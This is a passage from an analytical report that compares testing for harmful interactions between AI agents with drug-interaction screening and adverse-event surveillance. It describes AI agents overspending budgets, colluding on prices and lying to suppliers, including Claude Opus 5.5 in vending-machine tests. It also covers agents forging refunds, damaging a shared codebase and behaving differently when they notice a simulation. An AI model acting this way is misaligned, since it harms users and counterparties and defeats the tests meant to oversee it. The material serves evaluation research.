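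To find out whether a harm follows one model or needs a particular partner, a tester can run a grid, with every buyer model facing every seller model. Each cell of the grid holds the harm rate for one pair. If buyers and sellers each add a fixed amount to the risk, the rate in any cell should be:

expected rate = buyer's average + seller's average − average of the whole grid

Suppose three buyers each deal with three sellers, and the harm is a buyer exceeding its user's budget. In one grid, buyer X overspends in 12% of deals with every seller, and the other two buyers overspend in 2%. The problem is with X, and testing it with any seller would reveal it. In another grid, every pair has a rate of 2% except X with seller R, which has 32%. X's average is again 12%, but a developer that tested X only with the other two sellers would see nothing unusual. R's average is also 12% and the whole grid's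 is 5.3%, so the formula predicts 12 + 12 − 5.3 = 18.7% for that pair. The remaining 13.3 percentage points are specific to the pairing.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language models act as buyers and sellers, bargaining over real consumer products such as electronics and cars. The buyer had a budget and the seller knew the wholesale price. Some models consistently got better deals for their users than others. Some agents spent more than their budgets or accepted unreasonable prices, and weaker models exceeded their budgets more often than stronger ones. This looks more like a weakness in particular buyer models, whichever seller they face, than a problem with particular pairings.

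Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, compare offers and pay. All the models tested strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. Because every model tested had this bias, a developer could find it by running its own model on both sides of the market.

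For harms that require a second agent, the tester may be able to use a script instead of another developer's model. At set times during the simulated year, a scripted rival could email the agent a proposal to fix prices, to measure how often the agent accepts. Another script could accept whatever the agent proposes, to measure how often the agent starts a cartel itself. Thirty such runs with Opus 5.5 would cost about $14,000, and the developer could do them before release without a competitor's help. Scripts would miss schemes that develop over a long exchange between two capable models, so the tester would still need some mixed games, mainly for pairs in which one agent often proposes and the other often accepts.

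## How drug developers screen for interactions before approval

Drug companies cannot test every combination either. With 1,000 drugs, there are 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million triples. Even a trial of six volunteers for each pair would need about three million people. Companies instead test a new drug mainly against the proteins the body uses to get rid of drugs, because a few of these proteins handle many drugs.

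Some of the proteins are enzymes, mostly in the liver, that break drugs down. Others are transporters that carry drugs into and out of cells. If drug A blocks the enzyme that breaks down drug B, then B builds up in the blood and a normal dose can act like an overdose. Drug A can also cause the body to make more of the enzyme, which pharmacologists call induction, and B may then disappear too quickly to work. In both cases A, the drug that changes the other's level, is called the precipitant, and B is called the object. Older guidelines used the terms perpetrator and victim. A company has to test its new drug in both roles.

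For decades, regulators in different regions had their own guidelines for drug interaction studies, which used similar methods but differed in some details. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common technical rules for medicines, then wrote a single guideline. The European Medicines Agency's version, *ICH M12 Guideline on drug interaction studies* (2024), took effect in the European Union on 30 November 2024. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had announced the same guideline that August in *M12 Drug Interaction Studies* (2024).

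### Laboratory tests and cut-off values

To test the new drug as an object, the company finds out how the body eliminates it. Laboratory tests with human liver cells or single enzymes show which enzymes break the drug down. Later, a mass balance study in volunteers measures how much of a dose leaves the body by each route. If one enzyme accounts for at least 25% of the drug's elimination, the company generally needs to run a clinical trial that gives the drug with another that blocks that enzyme.

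To test the new drug as a precipitant, the company exposes seven liver enzymes and nine transporters to it. For each enzyme, the company measures the inhibition constant K, the concentration of the new drug at which the enzyme works at half its normal speed. It compares K with the highest concentration the drug reaches in patients' blood, counting only drug that is not bound to blood proteins. For transporters, it uses the concentration that halves transport instead of K.

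| What the new drug might do | What the company calculates | Result that rules out the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Block a liver enzyme reversibly | Peak free concentration in blood ÷ K | Below 0.02 |
| Block the enzyme CYP3A in the gut | Dose dissolved in 250 ml ÷ K | Below 10 |
| Destroy an enzyme over time | Rate of enzyme loss with the drug ÷ normal rate | Below 1.25 |
| Block P-gp or BCRP, which pump drugs back into the gut | Dose dissolved in 250 ml ÷ half-blocking concentration | Below 10 |
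| Block OATP1B1 or OATP1B3, which carry drugs into the liver | Free concentration entering the liver ÷ half-blocking concentration | Below 0.1 |
| Block OAT1, OAT3 or OCT2, which carry drugs into the kidney | Peak free concentration in blood ÷ half-blocking concentration | Below 0.1 |
| Block MATE1 or MATE2-K, which carry drugs from the kidney into urine | Peak free concentration in blood ÷ half-blocking concentration | Below 0.02 |

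Companies test for induction separately, using liver cells from at least three donors. A company cannot rule out induction if the drug at least doubles the cells' production of an enzyme's messenger RNA at less than 50 times the drug's peak level in blood, and the effect increases with concentration. This result in cells from just one donor is enough to raise the concern.

The cut-offs are cautious. At a ratio of 0.02, an enzyme would lose only about 2% of its activity if the liver received the same concentration of the drug as the rest of the body. The liver often receives more after someone swallows a pill, and the cut-off allows for this. The European Medicines Agency acknowledges that the transporter cut-offs are based on limited published data. For the UGTs, another family of enzymes, researchers have too few clinical results to set any cut-off.

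### The exposure formula

A drug that misses a cut-off may still be harmless, so the company can next estimate how large the effect would be. The measure is the exposure ratio, which is the object's total exposure with the precipitant divided by its total exposure without it. Exposure means the area under the curve of the drug's concentration in blood over time. For a precipitant that reversibly blocks one liver enzyme, M12's equation reduces to:

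exposure ratio = 1 / (f / (1 + I/K) + (1 − f))

Here f is the share of the object that the enzyme clears, I is the precipitant's concentration and K is its inhibition constant. If the enzyme clears 90% of the object (f = 0.9) and the precipitant's concentration is ten times its inhibition constant (I/K = 10), the enzyme works at one eleventh of its normal speed. Its contribution to clearance falls from 0.9 to 0.082, while the other routes still contribute 0.1. Total clearance falls to 0.182 of normal, so exposure rises 5.5 times.

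| Share cleared by the enzyme | I/K = 1 | I/K = 10 | Enzyme fully blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.83 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 10 | 100 |

The first row helps explain the 25% threshold. If an enzyme clears a quarter of a drug, blocking it completely raises exposure by only a third. A drug that depends almost entirely on one enzyme is dangerous because blocking that enzyme can raise exposure a hundredfold, as the last row shows.

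The company that makes the object can measure f, and the company that makes the precipitant can measure I and K, without either having the other's drug. The formula combines these values to predict how the two drugs will interact, even if nobody has tested them together.

The full equation also covers the gut wall, where enzymes destroy part of a swallowed dose before it reaches the blood. If half of the object normally survives the gut wall and the precipitant slows the gut enzyme by the same factor of 11, exposure rises by a further factor of 1.8, to about ten times its normal level. Other terms cover induction and the gradual destruction of enzymes. When a drug both blocks and induces an enzyme, the company must also calculate each effect alone, because an overestimate of one could hide the other.

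If the predicted ratio is between 0.80 and 1.25, the risk is low and the company can stop there. The equation tends to overestimate the risk, so a ratio outside that range leads to further study, which could be a clinical trial or a more detailed simulation. The simulation, known as a physiologically based pharmacokinetic model, follows both drugs through the organs over time.

### Trials with index drugs

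An index drug is one that pharmacologists understand well enough to use as a stand-in for all drugs that act by the same mechanism. A company tests whether its new drug blocks the enzyme CYP3A by giving volunteers midazolam, a sedative that CYP3A clears, once alone and once with the new drug. It tests whether other CYP3A blockers would raise the new drug's level by giving the new drug with a strong blocker such as itraconazole, an antifungal.

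Companies design these trials to produce the largest effect patients are likely to experience. They generally give the precipitant at the highest recommended dose and the shortest recommended interval. They prefer to test the same people with and without it, which removes much of the variation between individuals. They can also test several enzymes in one trial by giving a cocktail of index drugs, provided those drugs do not affect one another.

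A drug that raises exposure to a sensitive index drug at least fivefold is a strong inhibitor. A moderate inhibitor raises it from twofold to less than fivefold, and a weak one from 1.25-fold to less than twofold. Inducers have matching classes, and a strong one cuts exposure by at least 80%. These classes let the company extend its results to drugs it hasn't tested. If itraconazole doesn't affect the new drug's level, the company can generally assume that no other CYP3A inhibitor will. If a strong inhibitor of an enzyme raises the level a lot, the label can warn against every other strong inhibitor of that enzyme, and the company may be able to simulate the effect of weaker ones.

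A negative trial could also mean that the laboratory tests identified the wrong enzyme, in which case the company may need to look for another route.

Index drugs do not exist for transporters or for some enzymes, mainly because the available drugs act on several proteins. Companies then choose which drug to test with the new one largely by how likely patients are to take both. The results are useful to patients who take that combination but are harder to extend to others.

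### Terfenadine: a danger that the normal dose concealed

The FDA approved terfenadine, sold as Seldane, on 8 May 1985. It was the first antihistamine on the American market that caused no more drowsiness in trials than a placebo. The FDA's *Hoechst Marion Roussel, Inc., and Baker Norton Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Terfenadine* (1997), a notice proposing to withdraw the drug's approval, describes what went wrong after that.

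Before a dose of terfenadine reaches the general circulation, the enzyme CYP3A4 normally converts almost all of it into fexofenadine, which relieves the allergy. Terfenadine itself blocks potassium channels in the heart. This delays the heart's electrical recovery after each beat, which appears on an electrocardiogram as a longer QT interval. The delay can set off torsades de pointes, a fast abnormal rhythm that causes fainting and can turn into a fatal one. Patients who took the recommended dose were usually safe because hardly any terfenadine remained unconverted.

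Doctors at the National Naval Medical Center in Maryland saw the first recognised case in autumn 1989, according to *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development*. The FDA's *Ventricular Arrhythmia (Torsades de Pointes) Occurring in Association with Terfenadine Use* summarises a case published in 1990. A 39-year-old woman had been prescribed terfenadine and an antibiotic, and was also treating herself with ketoconazole, an antifungal that blocks CYP3A4. She had palpitations and fainted repeatedly over two days. Her QT interval, corrected for heart rate, was 655 milliseconds, above the normal upper limit of about 460 for women.

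A trial in six healthy volunteers, described in NEJM Clinician (1993), later reproduced the effect. The volunteers took terfenadine for a week before researchers added ketoconazole. All six then had unconverted terfenadine in their blood and longer QT intervals. The researchers took four of them off ketoconazole within a week because of these changes.

This was in effect the kind of strong-inhibitor trial that M12 now recommends, and six people were enough to show the interaction. A company running it in 1985 would have needed reasons to suspect the enzyme and to examine the heart. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers predict human doses, notes that drug companies then had no routine laboratory test for QT prolongation. Tests of terfenadine on its own also gave little warning, because both animals and people metabolized it efficiently.

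The FDA first tried to manage terfenadine's risks with warnings. Doctors received letters in 1990, 1992 and 1996, and a boxed warning was added to the drug's label in 1992. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported that when the FDA approved two new antibiotics in autumn 1991, it asked their makers, Abbott and Pfizer, to study each one with terfenadine, whose risks were already known.

The warnings reduced dangerous prescriptions but did not end them. Pharmacists' computer checks missed some, and patients kept leftover pills for the next allergy season, when they might be taking another medicine. The drug was still widely used in 1996, when its manufacturer counted 6.5 million prescriptions between January and November, according to The Spokesman-Review.

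The FDA approved fexofenadine as a separate drug on 25 July 1996. It gave patients essentially the same benefit as terfenadine without the risk to the heart, so the agency proposed withdrawing terfenadine in January 1997. The withdrawal took effect on 4 November 1998 (FDA, 1998). Regulators also changed how they screen other drugs. The first regulatory document on testing non-heart drugs for effects on the heart's electrical recovery appeared in 1997, and the international guidelines E14 and S7B later made such testing routine.

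### Mibefradil: a known mechanism and an unusable label

Roche and the FDA knew about the enzyme problem with mibefradil (Posicor), a drug for high blood pressure and chest pain, before the agency approved it. The Los Angeles Times article *POSICOR* reports that an FDA medical team leader warned of possible heart-rhythm risks in December 1996, and that the data already showed interactions with other drugs. Lemuel Moyé, a biostatistician on the FDA's advisory committee, worried that patients would take the drug in combinations whose effects nobody knew. The committee voted five to three to recommend approval, and the agency approved the drug on 20 June 1997.

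The label described the effect on liver enzymes and named three drugs that could build up to dangerous levels: astemizole, cisapride and terfenadine. Roche began selling mibefradil in August. By December, the FDA (1997) had received reports of dangerously slow heart rates in about 20 patients and seven reports of muscle injury in patients who also took simvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. Mibefradil does not injure muscle itself, but it interferes with the breakdown of simvastatin, which can injure muscle. The agency added simvastatin and a related drug, lovastatin, to the list of drugs that patients should never combine with mibefradil.

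The list of drugs that could be dangerous with mibefradil kept growing as reports came in after approval. Roche withdrew mibefradil on 8 June 1998, less than a year after its launch. The FDA (1998) listed 26 such drugs, including treatments for cancer, depression and irregular heartbeat, and concluded that standard warnings could not deal with so many. Roche Laboratories agreed in a letter to doctors, *Voluntary Market Withdrawal* (1998), that the prescribing information would be too complex to follow. Mibefradil had no special benefit to outweigh these risks, since many other drugs treated the same conditions.

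Doctors and others had reported mibefradil as a suspect in the deaths of 100 patients, according to the Los Angeles Times, though such reports do not establish that the drug caused the deaths. The danger also continued after patients stopped taking the drug. *FDA withdraws channel blocker* (1998) describes four patients who stopped taking mibefradil, started other drugs, and went into shock within 12 hours. One of them died. Roche then advised doctors to wait at least a week before starting patients on some replacement drugs.

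Better laboratory tests would have helped with terfenadine, but much less with mibefradil. The company had identified the mechanism, and the 26 listed drugs were ones that depend on the enzymes mibefradil blocked. Under M12, a company would classify such a drug by its effect on midazolam and could warn about a whole class of drugs from the start. The label would be more complete, but a doctor would still have to recognise every drug in the class, and a warning that covers too many common medicines is hard to follow.

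### What the method misses

M12 covers drugs that change each other's levels. It leaves out pharmacodynamic interactions, in which two drugs act on the same organ and their effects combine while both levels stay normal. Mibefradil may be an example. More than half of the patients with dangerously slow heart rates were also taking another drug that slows the heart, usually a beta-blocker. The FDA did not say how the two drugs had interacted, and a change in drug levels may have contributed. But two drugs that both slow the heart can be dangerous together even if they share no enzyme.

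Three-drug combinations are a second gap, since most trials examine two drugs at a time. Suppose one enzyme clears 50% of a drug, a second enzyme clears 40% and other routes clear 10%. Blocking the first enzyme doubles exposure, and blocking the second multiplies it by 1.67. Blocking both leaves only 10% of normal clearance, so exposure rises tenfold. A company that knows how much each route clears can calculate this in advance, whereas someone with only the two pairwise results might multiply them and expect a 3.3-fold rise.

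Mibefradil also posed a risk that involved three drugs. It was not expected to significantly affect pravastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug that the body clears by a different route. But the FDA warned against taking the two together with cyclosporine or tacrolimus, which suppress the immune system. Mibefradil raises the levels of these immunosuppressants, which interfere with the elimination of every drug in pravastatin's class. A trial of only mibefradil and pravastatin could therefore have missed the problem.

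Most trial volunteers are also healthier than the patients who will take the drug. Liver disease alone could raise terfenadine to dangerous levels. Some people inherit a nonworking version of an enzyme. The European Medicines Agency recommends leaving them out of trials that test the effect of blocking that enzyme, because blocking it would change little in them and dilute the average. But in the 50/40/10 example, a person born without the first enzyme already has twice the normal exposure, and a drug that blocks the second raises it to ten times normal. The agency recommends considering people with such genes when testing a drug's other elimination routes. Companies can also measure interactions within their larger trials in patients.

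### What could play the enzyme's part for AI agents

Testing by mechanism would save AI testers a great deal of work. If 21 agent products each have three versions in use, there are 3,780 pairings in which a version of one product buys from a version of another. If one number for each version as a buyer and one as a seller were enough to predict the harm in every pairing, testers would need only 126 measurements.

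One candidate for such a number is how readily an agent believes other agents. Suppose the harm is that a buyer's agent overpays because it believes a false claim. A tester could measure how often each seller makes false claims to a standard buyer, and how often each buyer acts on false claims from a script. If a seller lies in 20% of deals and a buyer acts on 30% of lies, the predicted harm rate for that pair is 6%. The script would serve as the index drug. Ideally, a buyer that believed none of the script's lies would be safe with any less persuasive seller.

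That last inference is the weak point. A strong CYP3A inhibitor can stand in for a weak one because both act on the same enzyme. But an agent that catches one kind of lie may miss another. For example, it may check a quoted price but believe a forged refund policy. Misconduct does not seem to be a single trait either. In the vending-machine tests, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to collude but still lied to a supplier about prices.

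Shared tools are a closer physical match to the proteins in drug testing, because one agent can harm another only through something they share, such as a message, a payment or a file. In Anthropic's coding experiment, the three Claude agents did damage through a shared codebase. A tester could list these channels and test each new agent on every one, much as drug companies test sixteen proteins. This would show where harm could occur, but not how much to expect. Residents of every Emergence World town had the same tools, but crime varied widely with the model.

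Common training data could give agents the same weaknesses, which might explain why every model in Microsoft's simulated marketplace favoured the first offer. But similarity can also prevent harm. The driving models that blocked an emergency vehicle had learned different conventions. Blocking an enzyme always raises the level of any drug it clears, whereas shared training might make one kind of harm more likely and another less likely.

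None of these candidates has a record comparable to CYP3A's, and building one will probably be hard. An enzyme works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but some agents notice that they are in a simulation and may behave differently. A deployer can also rewrite an agent's instructions overnight, which could change the trait the tester measured.

Drug researchers can also detect interactions more easily by measuring the drug's level in the blood instead of waiting for a patient to be harmed. That level changes in nearly every volunteer, so six people can be enough. An AI tester who counts harmful runs would need about 160 runs of each pair of models to reliably tell a 2.5% harm rate from a 10% one. An intermediate measure that changes in every run, such as the percentage by which a buyer overpays, would reduce the number of runs needed, but it would be useful only if it also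 predicted the serious harms.

A tester could check a proposed mechanism by using it to predict how untested pairs will behave. For example, the tester could measure credulity and lying separately in ten models, predict the harm rate for all 90 pairings of a buyer with a different seller, and then run 20 of them chosen at random. The mechanism would be worth using if its predictions were clearly more accurate than predictions based on testing each model with copies of itself. Neither Emergence World nor the vending-machine games tested a prediction of this kind.

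Drug companies have no index drug to represent the rest when they test for transporter interactions, so they test the combinations patients are most likely to take and are careful about extending the results to other combinations. AI testers are in roughly the same position for now. For an AI developer, the same approach would mean choosing counterparties by how often its agents are likely to meet them, perhaps from a shared reference panel.

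## How regulators find drug interactions after approval

Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely mainly on spontaneous reports to discover harms that trials missed. A spontaneous report describes one patient who became ill and lists the drugs the patient was taking. Such reports alerted the FDA to muscle injuries in patients who took mibefradil with simvastatin. Companies that run AI agents could report harmful encounters in the same way, and a regulator could then look for pairs of agents with more incidents than expected from each agent's separate record.

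### Who reports and what becomes public

In the United States, drug companies must report adverse events to the FDA, while doctors and patients can choose whether to report them. Federal regulations give a company 15 calendar days to report any event that is both serious and unexpected, wherever in the world it happened. Under an older FDA guidance document, companies must also report events in the United States that are minor or already known.

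For years the FDA kept reports of adverse drug events in its Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) and published them quarterly. It switched to daily publication in August 2025, according to HealthDay's *FDA Now Providing Daily Updates on Adverse Events* (2025). In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which replaces FAERS and takes over the databases for vaccines, medical devices and other products. The seven older databases processed about 6 million reports a year, according to the FDA.

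*Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the launch did not change the duty to submit reports. The format did change, with the FDA requiring drug companies to use a newer international data standard from 1 October 2026, according to Eglovitch's *FDA sets October deadline for new safety reporting format* (2026).

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of reports from many countries. Pooling these reports can reveal a problem sooner than one country's data would. VigiBase held 3.8 million reports in 2006. By the end of 2024 it held 39.9 million, excluding suspected duplicates (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025, *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*).

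People who report an adverse reaction can mark two drugs as having interacted, but few do. *Drug–drug interactions* (Alahmari, Fatani and Ahmed, 2025) counts 167,065 interaction cases from before April 2024 in FAERS, the FDA's adverse event database. That is about 0.5% of the 31.8 million records the database held in September 2025. Yet *A statistical methodology for drug–drug interaction surveillance* (Norén, Sundberg and colleagues, 2007) cites an estimate that interactions may cause between 6% and 30% of all adverse reactions. Its method therefore counts every report that lists both drugs, whether or not the reporter suspected an interaction.

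### From a table of reports to a signal

A signal is a statistical association in the reports that calls for investigation and does not prove a cause. The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* lists the ones the agency has identified. To find a signal for a single drug, analysts sort all the reports into a two-by-two table. Here is one with invented counts:

| Reports that list | Fainting | Other events | Total |
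|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| Only other drugs | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Fainting appears in 4% of the reports on drug X and in 1% of the rest. The proportional reporting ratio divides one share by the other:

proportional reporting ratio = (40 / 1,000) ÷ (10,000 / 1,000,000) = 4

The reporting odds ratio compares fainting with all other events instead of with the total:

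reporting odds ratio = (40 / 960) ÷ (10,000 / 990,000) = 4.1

Lecture slides from Uppsala University show that the proportional reporting ratio and the reporting odds ratio both divide an observed count by an expected one. If drug X had the same share of fainting reports as other drugs, 10 of its 1,000 reports would involve fainting. The observed count is 40, so the proportional reporting ratio is 4. The reporting odds ratio uses an expected count of 960 × 10,000 / 990,000, or about 9.7.

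Neither ratio measures a patient's risk, because nobody in the table took drug X and stayed well. But comparing reports with other reports has an advantage, because some under-reporting does not affect the odds ratio, as van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues showed in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*. If doctors reported only a tenth of all events with drug X, the 40 and the 960 would shrink by the same proportion and the ratio would still be 4.1. The same is true if doctors reported only a tenth of fainting cases, whatever the drug. But if a news story made doctors twice as likely to report fainting in patients on drug X, the 40 would become 80 and the ratio would double to 8.3.

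The ratios can differ widely even among similar drugs. *Risk of hyperglycemia with different statins by type and dose* gives reporting odds ratios for high blood sugar and diabetes with statins, the most common cholesterol-lowering drugs. The ratio was 6.1 for atorvastatin and 0.75 for pravastatin, so pravastatin on its own gave no signal.

### Testing a pair of drugs

To test a pair, an analyst has to predict how often an event would appear in reports listing both drugs if the two did not interact. Norén and colleagues use an additive baseline and work with odds, meaning reports of the event divided by reports of everything else. If neither drug changes the risk of everything else by much, those other reports are a rough stand-in for the missing number of prescriptions. The odds for each drug alone already include the background risk, so the formula subtracts it once:

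expected odds = odds with drug A only + odds with drug B only − odds with neither

They tried this on two drugs for blood fats, cerivastatin (a statin) and gemfibrozil. Taken together, the drugs can cause rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle.

| Reports that list | Share mentioning rhabdomyolysis | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither drug | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| Gemfibrozil only | 4% | 0.043 |
| Cerivastatin only | 25% | 0.333 |
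| Both drugs | 76% | 3.12 |

The expected odds are 0.043 + 0.333 − 0.001 = 0.375, which is a share of 27%. The database had 1,431 reports listing both drugs, so about 390 should have mentioned rhabdomyolysis, but 1,084 did, 2.8 times as many.

A multiplicative baseline gives the opposite answer. Gemfibrozil alone raises the odds of rhabdomyolysis to about 45 times the background odds, and cerivastatin alone raises them to about 340 times. Multiplying these predicts rhabdomyolysis in 94% of the reports on the pair. The real share was 76%, so a dangerous combination appears protective. Logistic regression, a standard method that multiplies odds in this way, missed the interaction. The problem is worst for events with a very low background rate, because even a modest share of reports for each drug is then a huge multiple of that rate.

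Small counts need a further correction. If analysts expect 0.01 reports of some event with a pair and receive one, the ratio is 100, but a single coincidence could explain it. Norén and colleagues add half a report to both numbers:

shrunk ratio = (observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)

The ratio of 100 shrinks to 2.9, while cerivastatin and gemfibrozil stay at 2.8. For terfenadine and ketoconazole, the combination that disturbed patients' heart rhythm, the database had five reports of ventricular fibrillation where the formula predicted 0.26, so the ratio shrinks from 19 to 7.2. The published measure, Ω (omega), is the base-2 logarithm of the shrunk ratio, so each one-point increase in Ω means the shrunk ratio has doubled. A combination counts as a signal when the whole 95% interval for Ω is above zero. With half a report added, this requires at least three reports.

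This method flagged 14,927 combinations of two drugs and one event in the whole WHO database as of the end of 2004. Nobody had yet reviewed them clinically, and some had odd explanations. For example, celecoxib and citalopram had a strong signal for "drug abuse", but the original reports described pharmacists who had dispensed one instead of the other because their brand names, Celebrex and Celexa, are similar. The drugs had not interacted, but the signal was still useful because the mix-ups put patients in danger.

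### Paroxetine and pravastatin

In 2011 Nick Tatonetti, Russ Altman and colleagues investigated an interaction between paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil, and pravastatin, sold as Pravachol. They studied it first in FDA reports, then in hospital records and then in mice. Stanford Medicine's *Dangerous side effect of common drug combination discovered by data mining* (2011) describes the work. The researchers estimated that between 500,000 and 1 million Americans were taking both drugs.

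None of the FDA reports on patients taking both paroxetine and pravastatin mentioned high blood sugar, so a test of the kind above would have found nothing. The researchers looked for indirect evidence instead. They took drugs already known to disturb blood sugar and recorded which other complaints, such as fatigue, tended to appear in reports about them. Then they searched for the same pattern among patients taking pairs of drugs with no known effect on blood sugar. For four pairs, the pattern appeared only when patients took both drugs, and the team chose paroxetine and pravastatin from these because so many people took them.

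Next they examined the electronic records of three hospitals. In 135 patients without diabetes, blood sugar rose by an average of 19 mg/dl after they began taking both drugs. In 104 patients with diabetes, it rose by 48 mg/dl. For comparison, doctors diagnose diabetes when two fasting measurements in a row reach 126 mg/dl.

A fatty diet had made the mice pre-diabetic. Neither drug alone raised their blood sugar further, but three weeks of both raised it from about 128 to 193 mg/dl. This is the best evidence in the study because the researchers decided which mice received which drugs, whereas in the hospital records something else could have changed when patients started treatment.

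The effect in people remains doubtful. A later comparison of California primary care records found no significant difference in blood sugar between people taking paroxetine with pravastatin and people taking 19 other combinations of a statin and a similar antidepressant. Only 65 of the 2,149 patients were taking paroxetine with pravastatin, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. It would also have missed an effect that all such combinations share.

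### TWOSIDES and the false alarms

Tatonetti and colleagues then applied data mining to drug pairs in general and released the results as a dataset called TWOSIDES. *Data-driven prediction of adverse drug reactions induced by drug-drug interactions* reports that the dataset contains 868,221 associations between 59,220 drug pairs and 1,301 adverse events. That is almost 15 events per pair, counting only those that neither drug clearly explains by itself. The paper warns against treating the associations as causal, because clinical studies may not have validated most of them.

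*Robust prediction of drug combination side effects in realistic settings* trains prediction models on a larger version, which has 4.5 million associations for 63,473 pairs of drugs. The 645 drugs it covers can form 207,690 pairs. If all these associations were real, almost a third of the possible pairs would have side effects of their own, about 72 each, which is hard to believe.

Some of the excess is repetition. *On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models* notes that "abnormal blood pressure", "high blood pressure" and "increased blood pressure" are separate entries. Chance probably accounts for more of it. Testing 59,220 pairs against 1,301 events takes 77 million tests. If no drugs interacted and each test had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the tests would produce 1.9 million of them, more than twice the number of associations in the original dataset. The real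 number would be lower because many combinations never appear in a report.

The team tried to remove spurious associations by comparing the reports on each drug with reports from similar patients. *Database of adverse events associated with drugs and drug combinations* says this filtered out about half of these associations. It also repeats the criticism that such matching can discard too much data and make bias worse.

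*Improving Detection of Arrhythmia Drug-Drug Interactions in Pharmacovigilance Data* compared 386 possible heart-rhythm interactions from the TWOSIDES dataset with reference works. The first reference list lacked 372 of them. A second work, Drugdex, described 10 of those 372 as well established, 39 as probable and 115 as theoretical, and did not describe the other 208. An entry in TWOSIDES therefore does little by itself to establish an interaction, though these figures do not give the share of false alarms, because a new discovery would also be missing from both works.

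Easy access to reports has since led to many weak papers. Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025) counts about 100 studies that mined FAERS for signals in 2021 and 600 in 2024. One linked sildenafil to pulmonary hypertension, a disease doctors prescribe it for. The journal *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* stopped accepting uninvited studies of this kind in July 2025. The GRADE Working Group (2026), which develops standards for judging medical evidence, criticizes papers that report statistically significant findings from large datasets without correcting for the number of tests.

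Even so, the method finds real dangers. Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist and one of its critics, told Retraction Watch that databases like FAERS may account for 60% to 70% of drug label changes after approval. One such analysis linked the diabetes drug pioglitazone to bladder cancer, and further studies supported the link.

### Errors that more reports do not fix

Shrinkage and stricter thresholds protect against chance. They don't help when the reports themselves are lopsided. Fusaroli and colleagues worked through examples from VigiBase:

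| Drug and event | What distorted the count | Observed and expected, all reports | Observed and expected, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin and stroke | Diabetes itself raises the risk of stroke | 167 and 114 | 81 and 166 |
| Hydrochlorothiazide and cough | Patients often also take ACE inhibitors, which cause cough | 512 and 455 | 322 and 331 |
| Docetaxel and loss of pleasure | Probably a lawsuit | 886 and 101 | 67 and 97 |
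| Venlafaxine and rhabdomyolysis, to 2003 | Statins filled the database with rhabdomyolysis reports | 15 and 23 | 14 and 6 |

The first three are false alarms that disappear when the analyst restricts the comparison to patients with diabetes, removes the reports that mention ACE inhibitors, or removes a cluster of near-identical reports. The signal for venlafaxine, an antidepressant, is true, but statin reports hid it by making rhabdomyolysis look common, which raised the expected count for every other drug. Without the statin reports, analysts could have seen the signal in 2003 instead of 2010.

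Publicity can have an even larger effect. Up to 1998, VigiBase had one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. A fraudulent paper then claimed a link, and 42 reports arrived in 1999, when 0.4 were expected. Lawyers can also inflate the number of reports about a pair of drugs. Norén and colleagues traced some of their strongest signals for cerivastatin with gemfibrozil, including one for depression, to about 600 very similar reports that one law firm had sent to a drug company.

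A report that lists two drugs known to be risky together doesn't show that they interacted. *Analysis of drug-drug interactions in spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports from EudraVigilance* examined individual European reports on such pairs. Certain antidepressants can cause bleeding when combined with anticoagulants, but only 14 of the 42 reports on that combination described bleeding.

Reading individual case reports closely can also reveal problems that report counts don't show. The asthma drug montelukast has 31 reports of sensitivity to light, slightly fewer than the 37 expected. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre still identified the problem in 2009, from 16 cases in eight countries. In four of those cases, the reaction went away when the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of the four it returned when the patient started again.

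### What a report about AI agents would need

The same calculation would work for incidents between AI agents, as long as each report names every agent present and its version. Norén and colleagues warn that when reports omit one of two interacting drugs, the other drug's own rate looks too high. This distortion could be severe for agents, which often lack information about what they are interacting with.

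Suppose a regulator collects reports of harmful deals, and agents A and B forge refunds much more often when they meet. Of the 200 reports in which the two met, 80 involve a forged refund. Another 1,800 reports involve A without B, and 1,800 involve B without A. Forged refunds make up 1% of each group and 1% of all other reports. The next table shows what the regulator would find if some reports on the pair named only one agent, with half of those naming A and half naming B.

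| A–B reports that name both agents | Forged refunds observed | Forged refunds expected | Shrunk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 80 | 2 | 32 |
| 50 | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row no longer shows a signal for the pair. Forged refunds now make up about 3% of the reports on each of A and B, so both models look three times as bad as the rest. Each developer could test its own model alone, find nothing wrong and reasonably dismiss the reports.

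One company's log would seldom identify both models in an interaction. A shop knows which AI product it runs and can look up the version, but it may see only messages from the customer's agent. The developer of the shop's model may be able to read those messages without learning which model wrote them. Anthropic and Emergence AI could trace every act in their experiments because, in each one, a single organisation ran all the agents. A deployer in a real market is more like the agents in the July Vending-Bench round, which saw their rivals only under human names.

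Some harms would generate no reports, because a customer, for example, has no way of knowing that two agents agreed on the price she paid. Testers could partly address this by looking for indirect evidence, as in the paroxetine study. They could record what else happens in markets where agents are known to collude, such as prices that match to the penny, and look for the same pattern elsewhere.

### Counting the encounters that went well

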